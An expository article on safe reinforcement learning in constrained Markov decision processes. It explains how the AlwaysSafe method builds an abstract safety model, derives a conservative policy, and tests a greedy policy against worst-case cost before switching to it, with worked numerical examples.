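# Switching from a conservative to a greedy policy during training without breaking safety constraints

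## What it takes to learn without breaking a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position and the temperature of its motors) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how much the step helped with the task, and the environment moves to a new state. Each pair of state and action has its own probabilities for the next state, which the agent does not know when it starts. An episode is a run of H steps from a starting state, and training consists of many episodes, K in all.

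Researchers describe such problems with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, possibly depending on the time step. Its expected return is the total reward of an episode, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only for the policy with the highest expected return.

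Many real tasks have a limit as well as a goal. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) mentions a robot arm that overheats if it makes too many movements in a row. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the arm gets hot, but would have to guess the size of the penalty, and a bad guess would leave the arm overheating or idle. Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), argues for keeping safety separate from the reward. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. Here, "safe" means only that a policy's expected total cost per episode is within ĉ, a limit set by the designer. The agent has to find the safe policy with the highest expected return.

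### A two-step example

Simão and colleagues illustrate their method on a CMDP small enough to solve by hand. An episode has two steps. In the first, neither action has a cost or reward, and the environment moves to state s10 with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise to state s11. In the second, the agent chooses between action a, which always has a cost of 1 and gives a reward of 1 only in s10, and action b, which has no cost and gives a reward of 1 only in s11. The cost limit is 0.1.

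In s11 the choice is easy, since b earns the reward for nothing and a costs 1 for no reward. All the cost of a sensible policy therefore comes from s10. Let q be the probability with which the policy plays a there. The agent reaches s10 with probability p, so the expected cost is pq and the expected return is pq + (1 − p). Raising q raises both by the same amount, and the best the agent can do is to spend the whole allowance: pq = ĉ, hence q = ĉ/p = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The expected return is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. (If p were smaller than ĉ, this formula would give a probability above 1. The 2021 paper overlooks the case; Simão adds in the thesis that the agent can then simply play a every time.)

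| Policy in the second step | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| b in both states | 0.1 | 0 |
| b in s11; a in s10 with probability 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b in s11; a in s10 every time | 1 | 0.9 |

The limit is expensive in this example. Without it the agent would earn 1, five times as much, at nine times the permitted cost.

The best safe policy also has to randomise. A policy that always took the same action in s10 would have to choose b to stay within the limit, and would earn only 0.1. The need to randomise is a general feature of CMDPs. Without a limit, an agent can plan backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state separately. This doesn't work with a cost limit, because any allowance used in one state is no longer available in the others. The standard solution is to plan with occupancies. An occupancy is the probability that the agent is in a given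 state at a given time step and takes a given action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of the occupancies, so the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Dividing the occupancy of each action by the total occupancy of its state then gives the policy.

### Why ordinary learners go over the limit

The calculation above used p, which an agent in training does not know. How much this matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, it can exceed the safety limit thousands of times without harming anyone, and only the final policy has to be safe. Simão and colleagues contrast this with what they call the "true" setting, where the agent learns in the real environment and safety matters in every episode, including the first. They observe that most learning algorithms for CMDPs guarantee safety only after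 learning ends, which makes them suitable mainly for simulators.

To tell whether a policy stays within the safety limit, the agent needs to know the real environment, but it has to run some policy to learn about that environment.

Most algorithms with proven guarantees handle the missing knowledge with a confidence set. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, uses the observed frequencies to estimate the transition probabilities, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. The agent estimates rewards and costs in the same way. The confidence set contains every environment model within these margins, which are wide enough that the set includes the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses the small number δ.

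The classic way to choose a policy given a set of models is optimism: the agent picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward. This works well for rewards because the agent either earns a lot or, if the model is wrong, collects data where its knowledge was poor. This gives a greedy policy, which is the one that looks best for reward on the current data when uncertainty is resolved in its favour.

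An algorithm can break the safety limit during training if it also uses optimistic estimates to decide which policies are safe. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses them this way in its algorithm, OptCMDP. At the start of each episode, OptCMDP assumes the lowest plausible cost for every state and action and the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set. It then solves a linear program for the best policy that stays within the limit under those assumptions, runs that policy for one episode and updates the counts. Assuming low costs keeps the truly optimal policy among those the program considers, so the program always has a solution and never underestimates the best achievable value, and the proof needs both properties.

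In the two-step example, suppose the agent's interval for p has a lower end L. The optimistic planner assumes p = L, because a rarer s10 lowers the average cost of action a and a more frequent s11 brings more reward at no cost. It therefore plays a in s10 with probability 0.1/L, when the correct probability is 0.1/0.9. With L = 0.8, the planner plays a one time in eight, and the true expected cost is 0.1125. Early in training, when L is still 0.1, the planner always plays a in s10, and the true expected cost is 0.9. Simão and colleagues derive the general formula, and I think it implies that the policy exceeds the limit whenever L is below the true p, which happens in nearly every episode in which the interval is correct.

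 This is no accident of noisy data. It follows from the optimism itself, and it fades only as the interval narrows.

Efroni and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total amount by which OptCMDP's policies exceed the limit over K episodes grows no faster than the square root of K, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on K. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) restate the bound in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* as order H²√(S³AK) for S states and A actions. The average excess per episode therefore goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing, doubling each time the number of episodes quadruples.

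That was a good result in 2020 for an agent that starts with no knowledge of transitions, rewards or costs, but it isn't safe enough for a machine that can hurt somebody. When Simão and colleagues ran OptCMDP on a small grid world with a cliff, its policies stayed over the limit for hundreds of episodes. On another test problem, it earned more than the best safe policy, which was possible only by exceeding the limit. In 2021, Liu and colleagues showed that an agent can keep the same square-root growth in lost reward with no violations if it starts with a policy that is strictly below the limit. Researchers have since used OptCMDP mainly as a point of comparison.

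### What "no violation" can mean

Claims of safe learning are hard to compare, because authors use the same words for guarantees of very different strength. Simão and colleagues use violation regret. Write Cₖ for the expected cost of the policy that the agent runs in episode k. Then

violation regret = Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − ĉ),

so that an episode over the limit adds its excess and a safe episode adds zero. A violation regret of zero means that every policy the agent ran, from the first episode on, had an expected cost within the limit. Liu and colleagues define zero violation in the same way and ask for it with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability covers the whole of training at once. It is the chance that the data do not mislead the agent about the environment.

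Simão's thesis distinguishes uncertainty about the environment from randomness within an episode. The uncertainty shrinks with more data, and the probability 1 − δ accounts for it. The randomness remains however much the agent learns, and the expected cost averages over it. In the two-step example, the best safe policy reaches s10 nine times in ten and plays a there one time in nine. It therefore incurs a cost of 1, ten times the limit, in one episode out of ten, but its violation regret is exactly zero because its expected cost is within the limit. An observer also couldn't detect a violation from a single episode. To plot each policy's expected cost, Simão and colleagues had to estimate it from 1,000 simulations.

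A stricter constraint would keep the cost within the limit in every run. Costs in the example come in whole units, so a limit of 0.1 would then forbid action a altogether, and the agent would earn 0.1, half of what the expected-cost limit allows. The expected-cost limit still bounds the risk in a single run. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that under a safe policy, the chance that an episode costs t or more is at most ĉ/t. In the example, the chance of a cost of 1 is therefore at most one in ten, and the optimal policy reaches that bound. That may be acceptable if the cost represents a motor running slightly warm, but hardly if it represents a robot falling down the stairs. As a compromise, some researchers constrain the tail of the cost distribution, meaning the worst few per cent of episodes.

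Other work defines safety in terms of individual states, requiring that the agent never enter a catastrophic state, or do so only with very small probability. Shields take this approach, restricting the agent's actions at each step to those from which safety can still be guaranteed. A CMDP can express the absolute version if the designer gives every forbidden state a cost of 1 and sets ĉ to zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent enters such a state with probability zero. This removes any room to trade a little risk for reward, which was the attraction of a cost limit.

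The weakest guarantee lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. It sums Cₖ − ĉ with its sign, and only a positive total counts as a violation. Suppose the agent in the example alternates between always playing b, at an expected cost of 0, and playing a in s10 with probability 2/9, at an expected cost of 0.2. The signed total is zero after every second episode. Yet half of the policies have an expected cost of twice the limit, and after 1,000 episodes the violation regret is 50 and still growing linearly. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the signed version soft violation and the version without offsets hard violation, and warn that hard violation can grow linearly even when soft violation is zero. They add that slow growth of either total still does not make each episode safe.

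The distinction between the signed total and the stricter measure matters in practice because many popular algorithms are Lagrangian. These methods penalize cost, raising the penalty when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the estimate is below. This takes less computation than solving a large linear program. Efroni and colleagues analysed two such algorithms alongside OptCMDP, but could bound only the signed total for them, and suspected that the gap was not just a weakness of their proof. Liu and colleagues later listed all three algorithms with the same violation bound, which is correct for signed totals but doesn't show that only OptCMDP has a proof for the stricter measure.

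From here on, "safe during training" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode of training. A low expected cost in one episode does not offset a violation in another, but an episode whose actual cost exceeds the limit by chance is not a violation if its expected cost is within the limit.

### What the agent needs before the first episode

An agent that knows nothing cannot meet this standard. Before the first episode, its confidence set includes a model in which every action in every state costs 1. Every policy costs H per episode in that model, so if the limit is below H, no policy is safe in every model the agent has to consider. The agent needs some outside knowledge about costs, because without it the agent cannot tell which actions are cautious.

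The usual way to use that knowledge is through a conservative policy, which somebody has established to be safe before the agent learns the environment and which usually earns less reward. In the two-step example, anyone who knows that b has zero cost can choose the policy of always playing b, which earns 0.1, without knowing p. Liu and colleagues assume that the designer gives the agent such a policy and its expected cost. Simão and colleagues instead have the agent compute one from an abstract safety model, a smaller model that keeps only what is needed to predict cost.

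The agent can then run the conservative policy while it learns, and switch to a greedy policy once that policy passes a safety test, which checks its expected cost under every model in the confidence set. The test depends on the least favourable model in the set, whereas OptCMDP searches the same set for the most favourable one. How soon the agent can switch depends on what it learns while running the conservative policy. The example makes this easy because the first step leads to s10 or s11 with the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so it learns p as fast by playing b as it would by playing anything else. In an environment where the conservative policy avoids the informative states, the agent could collect data for a long time and be no closer to switching.

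## Building the safety model and the conservative policy

AlwaysSafe computes its conservative policy from the abstract safety model, so the designer has to build that model before the first episode. Simão and colleagues consider this reasonable because many features of a state often affect only the reward. For example, a mobile robot needs a map that shows the stairs, but its risk of falling down them doesn't depend on which room it is supposed to reach. An expert may therefore be able to model the part of the environment that produces cost, even if nobody could model the rest.

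### Choosing the variables

The procedure works on a factored CMDP, in which a state is a list of values, one for each state variable. A variable's parents are the variables whose present values affect its next value. Most variables are among their own parents, since a robot's next location depends on where it is now. Given the present state and the action, the variables take their next values independently of one another. The probability of a next state s′ is then a product with one factor per variable X:

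P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ P(s′[X] | s[Pa(X)], a),

where s[X] is the value of X in state s, and Pa(X) stands for the parents of X. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents needs a table of four rows for each action, however many other variables there are. The cost is a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables. Simão lists several practical uses of factored models, among them an assistant for operating a power plant and a system that regulates the flow of water in a dam.

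With the problem in this form, the designer can build the safety model in four steps:

1. List the state variables and the parents of each.
2. Mark every variable that appears in the cost.
3. Mark the parents of every marked variable, and repeat until this adds nothing new. A variable counts as a parent if it has an influence under even one action.
4. Drop the unmarked variables. All ground states that agree on the marked ones become a single abstract state.

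The marked variables are the ancestors of the cost, meaning all the variables that can influence it over any number of steps. The designer then has to supply the costs and transition probabilities only for these variables.

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot whose state space is about the right size for trying this out. The robot fetches mail and coffee and tidies a lab. Its state has six variables. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab each have five possible values, with 0 the messiest for tidiness. The other four variables are yes-or-no: whether there is mail in the user's box, whether the robot has the mail, whether the user has asked for coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states.

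The original example has no safety limit, so suppose that every step with the lab at tidiness 0 has a cost of 1, because somebody might trip. Only tidiness appears in this cost. The robot's location is a parent of tidiness, because the action "tidy" works only in the lab. Location's only parent is itself, because a move takes the robot to the next place, perhaps nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The marking stops at these two variables, so the safety model omits mail and coffee and has 25 abstract states. With seven actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 400 × 7 × 400 = 1,120,000 entries for the ground model and 25 × 7 × 25 = 4,375 for the safety model. The designer needs to know how often the lab gets messier by itself, but not how often mail arrives or the user wants coffee.

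The same robot needs a different safety model for each kind of cost:

| Each step costs 1 if | Variables in the cost | Further ancestors | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lab is at tidiness 0 | tidiness | location | 25 |
| the robot has coffee in the hallway | location, robot has coffee | none | 10 |
| the robot has the mail | robot has the mail | location, mail in the box | 20 |

In the last row, mail in the box has no cost itself. It belongs in the model because having the mail has a cost, and the robot can pick up mail only if there is some in the box.

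Simão and colleagues give the example of a taxi that must not run out of fuel, for which the passenger's position is irrelevant. The version in Simão's thesis has five variables. The safety model drops the passenger's location and destination but keeps the taxi's location, which determines whether it can refuel. The cost may even depend only on the action. Simão and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem in which moving costs 1 and staying costs nothing in every state. Because no variable appears in the cost, the procedure merges all three states into one.

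### When merging states is exact

A safety model is useful only if it predicts the same costs as the ground model. Simão and colleagues give a condition for this, which they call cost-model-irrelevance. Let φ(s) be the abstract state that contains the ground state s. Whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the condition requires for every action a that

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a), and

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a) for every abstract state s̄,

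with both sums running over the ground states s′ inside s̄. Merged states must have the same cost and the same probability of leading into each merged successor. They need not lead to the same ground states. The office robot may be in the lab with mail waiting or without it, and those two situations have different futures as far as the mail goes, but the chances for location and tidiness are identical.

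The condition adapts an older one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five ways of merging states that Li and colleagues set out in 2006. One of them preserves the model of a single step and requires equal rewards and transition probabilities. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) equates it with stochastic bisimulation, a standard notion of when two states behave alike. A policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the ground model. Simão and colleagues replaced the reward in the condition with the cost. This lets the designer merge many more states, because their rewards can now differ, but the best policy in the smaller model is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in the ground model.

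The ancestor procedure always meets the condition, and the proof is short. Take two ground states s₁ and s₂ that agree on every ancestor. Their costs are equal because every variable in the cost is an ancestor. For the transition probabilities, pick any abstract state s̄. The ground states inside it share the same ancestor values and run through every combination of the dropped variables. By the product form, the probability of each is a factor for the ancestors times a factor for the dropped variables. The ancestor factor is the same for all of them, so it comes out of the sum. What is left is the total probability of all combinations of dropped values, which is 1. Therefore

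Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = ∏ P(s̄[X] | s₁[Pa(X)], a),

where the product runs over the ancestors only. Every parent of an ancestor is itself an ancestor, because the marking in step 3 went on until it found nothing new. So s₁ and s₂ agree on everything that appears on the right, and swapping one for the other leaves the value unchanged.

The proof assumes that the variables are independent, but the model can still be exact when they are not. Suppose the office robot sometimes fails to hand over the coffee. "Robot has coffee" and "user has asked for coffee" then either both change or both stay the same, so their next values are not independent. The ten-state model for coffee in the hallway keeps "robot has coffee" and drops "user has asked for coffee". It is still exact because the chance of a successful delivery depends only on where the robot is and whether it has coffee, and the model includes both.

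The procedure also doesn't always find the smallest exact model, as Simão and colleagues point out, because it can only keep or drop whole variables. Suppose a cost depended only on whether a robot was in the hallway, and each action gave the same chance of entering the hallway from every other room. Two abstract states would then be enough, but the procedure would keep all five locations.

### Missing influences and models that do not shrink

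Omitting an influence can do far more damage than keeping an unnecessary variable. Suppose the designer forgets that the office robot can tidy the lab only from inside it. Tidiness then seems to have only itself as a parent, and the safety model shrinks from 25 states to five. The smaller model merges two states with tidiness 0, one with the robot in the lab and the other with the robot in the hallway. Their costs are equal, but "tidy" leads to tidiness 1 only from the lab, so merging them violates the condition.

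For example, suppose a ten-step episode starts with the robot in the hallway and the lab at tidiness 0, with no random messes and a cost limit of 1. The five-state model predicts that tidying at every step has a cost of 1, all from the first step, which would make this policy safe. The true cost is 10, because the robot spends the whole episode tidying in the wrong room.

Measuring how often "tidy" works would not fix this model. If the robot spent half its time in the lab during data collection, the measured success rate would be one half, which is correct only for policies that spend the same share of time there. An agent in training keeps changing its policy. AlwaysSafe also puts no margin of error around the safety model, so a wrong number in the model directly affects the predicted cost.

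Past events can also matter. Whether a robot arm is about to overheat depends on how much it has moved recently, which you can't tell from its current position. Simão and colleagues suggest tracking how often the motor ran in the last hour, which makes the relevant history part of the current state. Boutilier and colleagues note that whenever the next state depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, the designer can enlarge the state until the current one is enough to predict the next. The model then has the Markov property, which every calculation in this section relies on. A smaller version of a model may lack this property even if the full model has it. Allen, Parikh and colleagues warned in 2021 that the abstract states agents learn from rich observations, such as camera images, are not guaranteed to preserve it.

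A designer who is unsure whether the model needs a variable should keep it, along with its ancestors. The model stays exact with an unnecessary variable, but building it takes more work because the designer has to know the transition probabilities of every variable included.

In the cliff grid that Simão and colleagues use in their experiments, every variable matters for safety. The grid has four rows and six columns. The agent walks from one bottom corner to the other, and the cells between them are the cliff. Each move has a reward of −1, and a fall has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Walking directly above the cliff has a cost of 2 per cell, walking one row higher has a cost of 1 per cell, and the top row has no cost. The limit on expected cost is 2. One sensible route takes 9 moves and crosses four cells with a cost of 1 each, for a total cost of 4. The other goes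 along the top row in 11 moves at no cost. The best safe policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, which gives an expected cost of 2 and an expected return of −10.

The cost depends on both the row and the column, so the procedure drops neither, and the safety model has the same states and transition probabilities as the ground model. The guarantee still holds, but the designer has to know the transition probabilities in advance, which leaves only the rewards to learn and defeats much of the purpose. The conservative and greedy policies are also the same, so the agent has nothing to switch between. AlwaysSafe never went over the limit on this grid, but that is weak evidence about unknown environments, because the agent had the true transition probabilities from the start, whereas OptCMDP had to learn them.

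Exact merging helps only when states are identical in the respects that matter. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) merge states that are nearly alike and bound the resulting loss of reward, but this bound does not limit the safety cost.

### From the safety model to a safe policy

With an exact safety model in hand, AlwaysSafe finds a conservative policy by solving a linear program with two linked sets of occupancies. The ground occupancies cover the full states, and the program maximises the optimistic reward that they add up to. The abstract occupancies, written zₜ(s̄, a) for action a in abstract state s̄ at time t, cover the merged states. Three requirements tie them down: each must equal the sum of the ground occupancies it covers, together they must follow the transition probabilities of the safety model, and they must stay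 within the cost limit,

Σ zₜ(s̄, a) C̄(s̄, a) ≤ ĉ,

where C̄ is the cost in the safety model and the sum runs over all abstract states, actions and time steps. Dividing the abstract occupancies in the usual way gives the conservative policy, which Simão and colleagues call the abstract policy. It treats merged states alike, because it depends on the ground state s only through φ(s). The ground occupancies of the same solution give the greedy policy, which can treat them differently.

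The conservative policy has the same expected cost in the ground model as in the safety model. The proof is by induction over the steps of an episode. At the start, each abstract state has the same probability in both models. Suppose this is still true at time t. The policy's choice depends only on the abstract state, so each action also has the same probability in both models. By the exactness condition, the abstract state and the action determine the cost of the step and the probability of each abstract state at time t + 1. These probabilities are therefore the same in both models at t + 1, and by induction at every step. The expected total cost is then also the same, and the linear program has kept it within ĉ.

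The argument doesn't involve the rewards or the behaviour of the dropped variables, so the agent can be entirely wrong about both and still be safe in its first episode. Nor does the guarantee carry the usual probability of failure δ: if the safety model is correct, the expected cost is within the limit for certain. (The theorem does assume that the confidence set contains the true model, but this has no part in the cost calculation. Without it, the linear program might have no solution.)

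*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that merging states by bisimulation preserves the whole distribution of returns, not only its average, for any policy that treats merged states alike. If the same result is applied to cost instead of reward, the safety model also gives the correct probability of an episode with unusually high cost, so a designer could use it to check a limit on the tail of the cost distribution.

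If the ground model has a safe policy, the safety model has one too, even though it drops some variables. Summing the safe policy's occupancies over merged states gives occupancies that follow the safety model's transition probabilities and have the same expected cost. These sums therefore define a conservative policy that is just as safe. Keeping the dropped variables could improve only the reward.

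### How much reward the conservative policy gives up

In the two-step example, the state consists of the time step and a binary variable that separates s10 from s11. In the second step, action a costs 1 in both states, so the cost depends only on the step and the action. The procedure therefore drops the binary variable, which merges s10 and s11. The unknown probability p also disappears, because the first step now always leads to the merged state.

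The limit of 0.1 allows action a with probability at most 0.1 in the merged state. The conservative policy plays a with this maximum probability in both s10 and s11, so its expected cost is 0.1 whatever the value of p. With p = 0.9, it earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from playing a in s10 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from playing b in s11, for a total of 0.18. The best safe policy earns 0.2.

Only half of the difference comes from not knowing p. The other half arises because the conservative policy can't distinguish s10 from s11, so it wastes some of its allowance in s11, where a brings no reward. A policy that plays a with probability 0.1 in s10 and never in s11 has an expected cost of 0.1p, which is within the limit for every possible p, so the agent could run it safely without knowing p. It earns 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, which is 0.01 more than the conservative policy. Increasing this to 0.2 requires knowing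 p.

| Policy in the second step | Return at p = 0.9 | Return for any p of at least 0.1 | Safe without knowing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with probability 0.1 in both states | 0.18 | 0.9 − 0.8p | yes |
| a with probability 0.1 in s10, never in s11 | 0.19 | 1 − 0.9p | yes |
| a with probability 0.1/p in s10, never in s11 | 0.20 | 1.1 − p | no |

In this example, ignoring the difference between the states and not knowing p reduce the return by the same amount for every value of p, because each step down the table adds 0.1 × (1 − p). Other problems will divide the loss differently. But more data about p can't recover the part lost by merging the states, as long as the agent keeps to policies that treat s10 and s11 alike.

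The conservative policy is not always the best policy that treats merged states alike. The linear program chooses occupancies to maximise the greedy policy's return, and averaging over merged states then gives the conservative policy. Suppose p were 0.2 and the agent knew it. The greedy policy would play a in s10 half of the time and never in s11, which uses the full allowance of 0.1. Averaging gives a conservative policy that plays a with probability 0.1 everywhere and earns 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. Always playing b also treats the two states alike, but it has no cost and earns 0.8.

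Neither loss is large in this example, but it can be when the task depends mainly on the dropped variables. The taxi's conservative policy receives no information about where the passenger is waiting or wants to go. In Simão's experiment, with the cost limit set to zero, this policy stayed within the limit throughout 5,000 training episodes but never reached the optimal return.

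## Testing the greedy policy and switching to it

To earn more than the conservative policy does, the agent has to act differently in states that the safety model merges. The greedy policy does this, but its expected cost then depends on how often each of those states comes up, which the agent has to learn. AlwaysSafe therefore checks the greedy policy against the whole confidence set before running it. An episode goes as follows:

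1. Update the counts, the estimates and their margins of error.
2. Solve a linear program, and read both the conservative and the greedy policy from its solution.
3. Calculate the highest expected cost that the greedy policy has in any model of the confidence set.
4. If this worst-case cost is at most ĉ, run the greedy policy for one episode. Otherwise run the conservative policy or, in the more advanced version, plan again with a lower cost limit.

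### Planning with unknown transition probabilities

The program in step 2 works with occupancies. Let yₜ(s, a) be the occupancy of action a in state s at time t, and let xₜ(s, a, s′) be the probability that the agent takes this action there and then moves to s′. These numbers describe a possible episode if they satisfy three equations:

Σ y₁(s, a) = μ(s), summing over a,

yₜ(s, a) = Σ xₜ(s, a, s′), summing over s′,

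Σ yₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ xₜ(s, a, s′), summing over a on the left and over s and a on the right.

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The second equation requires every visit to a state to be followed by a transition to some next state, and the third requires that the agent be in a state only if it has just moved there.

If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it would add xₜ(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) yₜ(s, a), and the description would be complete. In training it has only an estimate P̂ with a margin of error e. If the program chose the transition probabilities along with the occupancies, it would have to multiply one unknown by another, and it would no longer be linear. The x variables get round this. The program never handles a transition probability by itself, and only requires that

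(P̂ − e) yₜ(s, a) ≤ xₜ(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + e) yₜ(s, a).

Since P̂ and e are known numbers, both bounds are linear in y. Dividing x by y gives the transition probabilities that the solution relies on. OptCMDP uses the same method, and Efroni and colleagues point out that it makes the program larger than one for planning in a single fixed model, by a factor of about the number of states. For the office robot, the program would need 1,120,000 x variables per time step. Simão reduces this number by assuming that the agent knows which states can follow which, so the program can leave out impossible moves.

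AlwaysSafe keeps these constraints and adds the abstract occupancies zₜ(s̄, a), which tie the plan to the safety model and the cost limit. Of all the plans that remain, the program picks the one with the highest reward, taking each reward at the top of its margin. (The slides with which Simão and colleagues presented the method in 2021 describe OptCMDP as using the lower bound of the reward and the upper bound of the cost. That is the wrong way round, and the formula on the same slide has it right.)

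Suppose that in the two-step example the agent has estimated p correctly at 0.9, with a margin of 0.05, and already knows the rewards. The program can choose any p between 0.85 and 0.95. It chooses 0.85, and the second step of its plan has these occupancies:

| | Action a | Action b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| s11 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Merged state | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

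The greedy policy, which comes from the first two rows, plays a with probability 0.10/0.85 = 0.118 in s10 and never in s11. The conservative policy, which comes from the last row, plays a with probability 0.10 in both states. The predicted return is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is more than any safe policy can achieve.

The greedy policy's expected cost would be exactly the permitted 0.1 if the agent reached s10 as rarely as assumed in the program. The agent actually reaches s10 nine times in ten, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.118 = 0.106, which is over the limit.

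### The worst-case cost

The agent can't calculate the figure of 0.106, which depends on the true p. What it can do is fix the greedy policy and look for the least favourable model. The test does this with a second linear program, which has the same x, y and z variables and the same margins. It adds the constraint

yₜ(s, a) = π(a | s, t) Σ yₜ(s, a′), summing over a′,

where π is the greedy policy. The action probabilities are now constants, so the constraint is linear and the program can vary only the transition probabilities. It maximises the expected cost Σ zₜ(s̄, a) C̄(s̄, a). The agent runs the greedy policy if the maximum is at most ĉ. Simão and colleagues note that a yes-or-no check for a single model above the limit could be faster. They calculate the maximum because its distance from the limit is useful for tightening.

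In the example, the least favourable p is 0.95. The worst-case cost is 0.95 × 0.118 = 0.112, so the greedy policy fails the test and the agent runs the conservative one.

| Policy | Probability of a in s10 | Probability of a in s11 | True cost | Worst-case cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.118 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.206 |
| Best safe policy | 0.111 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
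| Conservative | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

The best safe policy would fail as well. Its true cost equals the limit, so its worst-case cost is above the limit whenever p is uncertain. More data would not help the greedy policy pass. If the interval for p runs from L to U, the greedy policy plays a in s10 with probability ĉ/L, and its worst-case cost is ĉU/L, which is above ĉ because U is always above L with finite data. (When L is below ĉ, the greedy policy always plays a in s10 and fails by a wide margin.) An agent that relied on this test alone would run the conservative policy forever.

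The limit causes the trouble here. If it were 0.95, the greedy policy would play a in s10 every time, at a true cost of 0.9, and would pass the test as soon as U fell to 0.95. The plain test is good enough when the policy that earns the most costs less than the limit, but in many problems reward and cost rise together, and the best policy's cost reaches the limit.

Simão and colleagues mention in a footnote that the test could allow a small error ε, passing any policy with a worst-case cost of at most ĉ + ε. They call the result approximately safe. In the example, with ε = 0.01, the greedy policy would pass once the margin fell to 0.043, at which point its true cost would be 0.105. Every episode from then on would be over the limit, and the excess would shrink only as the interval narrowed.

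### Details of the test

The greedy policy needs action probabilities in every ground state, but dividing occupancies doesn't always provide them. Before the first episode, the interval for p runs from 0 to 1, and in the most favourable model the agent never reaches s10. Both occupancies in s10 are then zero, so the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. The test will detect an unsafe choice whatever rule the programmer uses for such states, but a poor rule makes the policy fail unnecessarily. If the agent played a and b with equal probability in s10, the worst-case cost would be 0.5. A better rule is to copy the conservative policy, which always plays b in this first plan and so gives a worst-case cost of 0.

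The test is also stricter than necessary because the linear program can choose different transition probabilities for the same state and action at different time steps, although the real ones don't change during an episode. This can only raise the maximum, so a policy that passes is still safe.

A more expensive omission concerns the safety model. The planning program requires the abstract occupancies to follow the known transition probabilities:

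Σ zₜ₊₁(s̄′, a) = Σ P̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) zₜ(s̄, a),

with the left side summed over a, and the right side over s̄ and a. The 2021 paper leaves this equation out of the test, and so does Simão's thesis. The test then treats facts that the designer supplied as if the agent still had to learn them.

Suppose the office robot starts a two-step episode in the lab at tidiness 0, and the limit on expected cost is 1.2. The greedy policy tidies in the first step, and the designer knows that tidying works nine times in ten. The expected cost is therefore 1.1, with 1 from the first step and 0.1 from the second. But if the robot has tidied only a few times, the margin on its own estimate may allow any chance of success between 0.7 and 1. The test without the equation uses 0.7, which gives an expected cost of 1.3, so it rejects a safe policy. The robot would also have to learn the chance of success separately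 for each of the 16 combinations of mail and coffee, because it keeps a separate count for every ground state.

Adding the equation is safe, because the true model satisfies it whenever the safety model is exact. A programmer can go further and apply the known probabilities to each ground state by itself:

Σ xₜ(s, a, s′) = P̄(s̄′ | φ(s), a) yₜ(s, a), summing over the ground states s′ in s̄′.

Merged states share these probabilities, so this also holds in the real environment, and it leaves the test fewer models to consider. It also allows a faster calculation than a linear program, because each constraint now concerns a single state and action. The agent can work backwards from the last step, giving the next states with the highest remaining cost as much probability as the constraints allow.

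With a cost limit of zero, the missing equation can determine whether the agent ever switches. The plan then uses only actions that have no cost and can't lead to a later cost if the agent continues with the plan's actions. If the greedy policy keeps to these actions, including in ground states where it has to copy the conservative policy, it has zero cost in any model that agrees with the safety model and passes the complete test in the first episode. The printed test can reject the same policy for as long as the margins leave a small chance of reaching a costly state.

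That argument fails if the policy acts at random in ground states that the plan doesn't cover. This may be why an agent that always ran the greedy policy exceeded the limit of zero early in Simão's taxi experiment, even though its plan was tied to the safety model.

### Tightening the limit

Since the greedy policy in the two-step example fails by spending all of its allowance under favourable assumptions, the remedy is to plan for a smaller allowance. Simão and colleagues multiply the cost limit by a factor β and search for a value that works:

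1. Start with β = 1.
2. Solve the planning program with the limit βĉ. If it has no solution, run the conservative policy.
3. Calculate the worst-case cost W of the new greedy policy. If W ≤ ĉ, run this policy.
4. Otherwise lower β by α(W − ĉ)/ĉ, where α is a step size, and return to step 2.

Only the planning uses the lower limit. The test still compares the worst-case cost with the real limit, and the gap between the two limits creates room for error.

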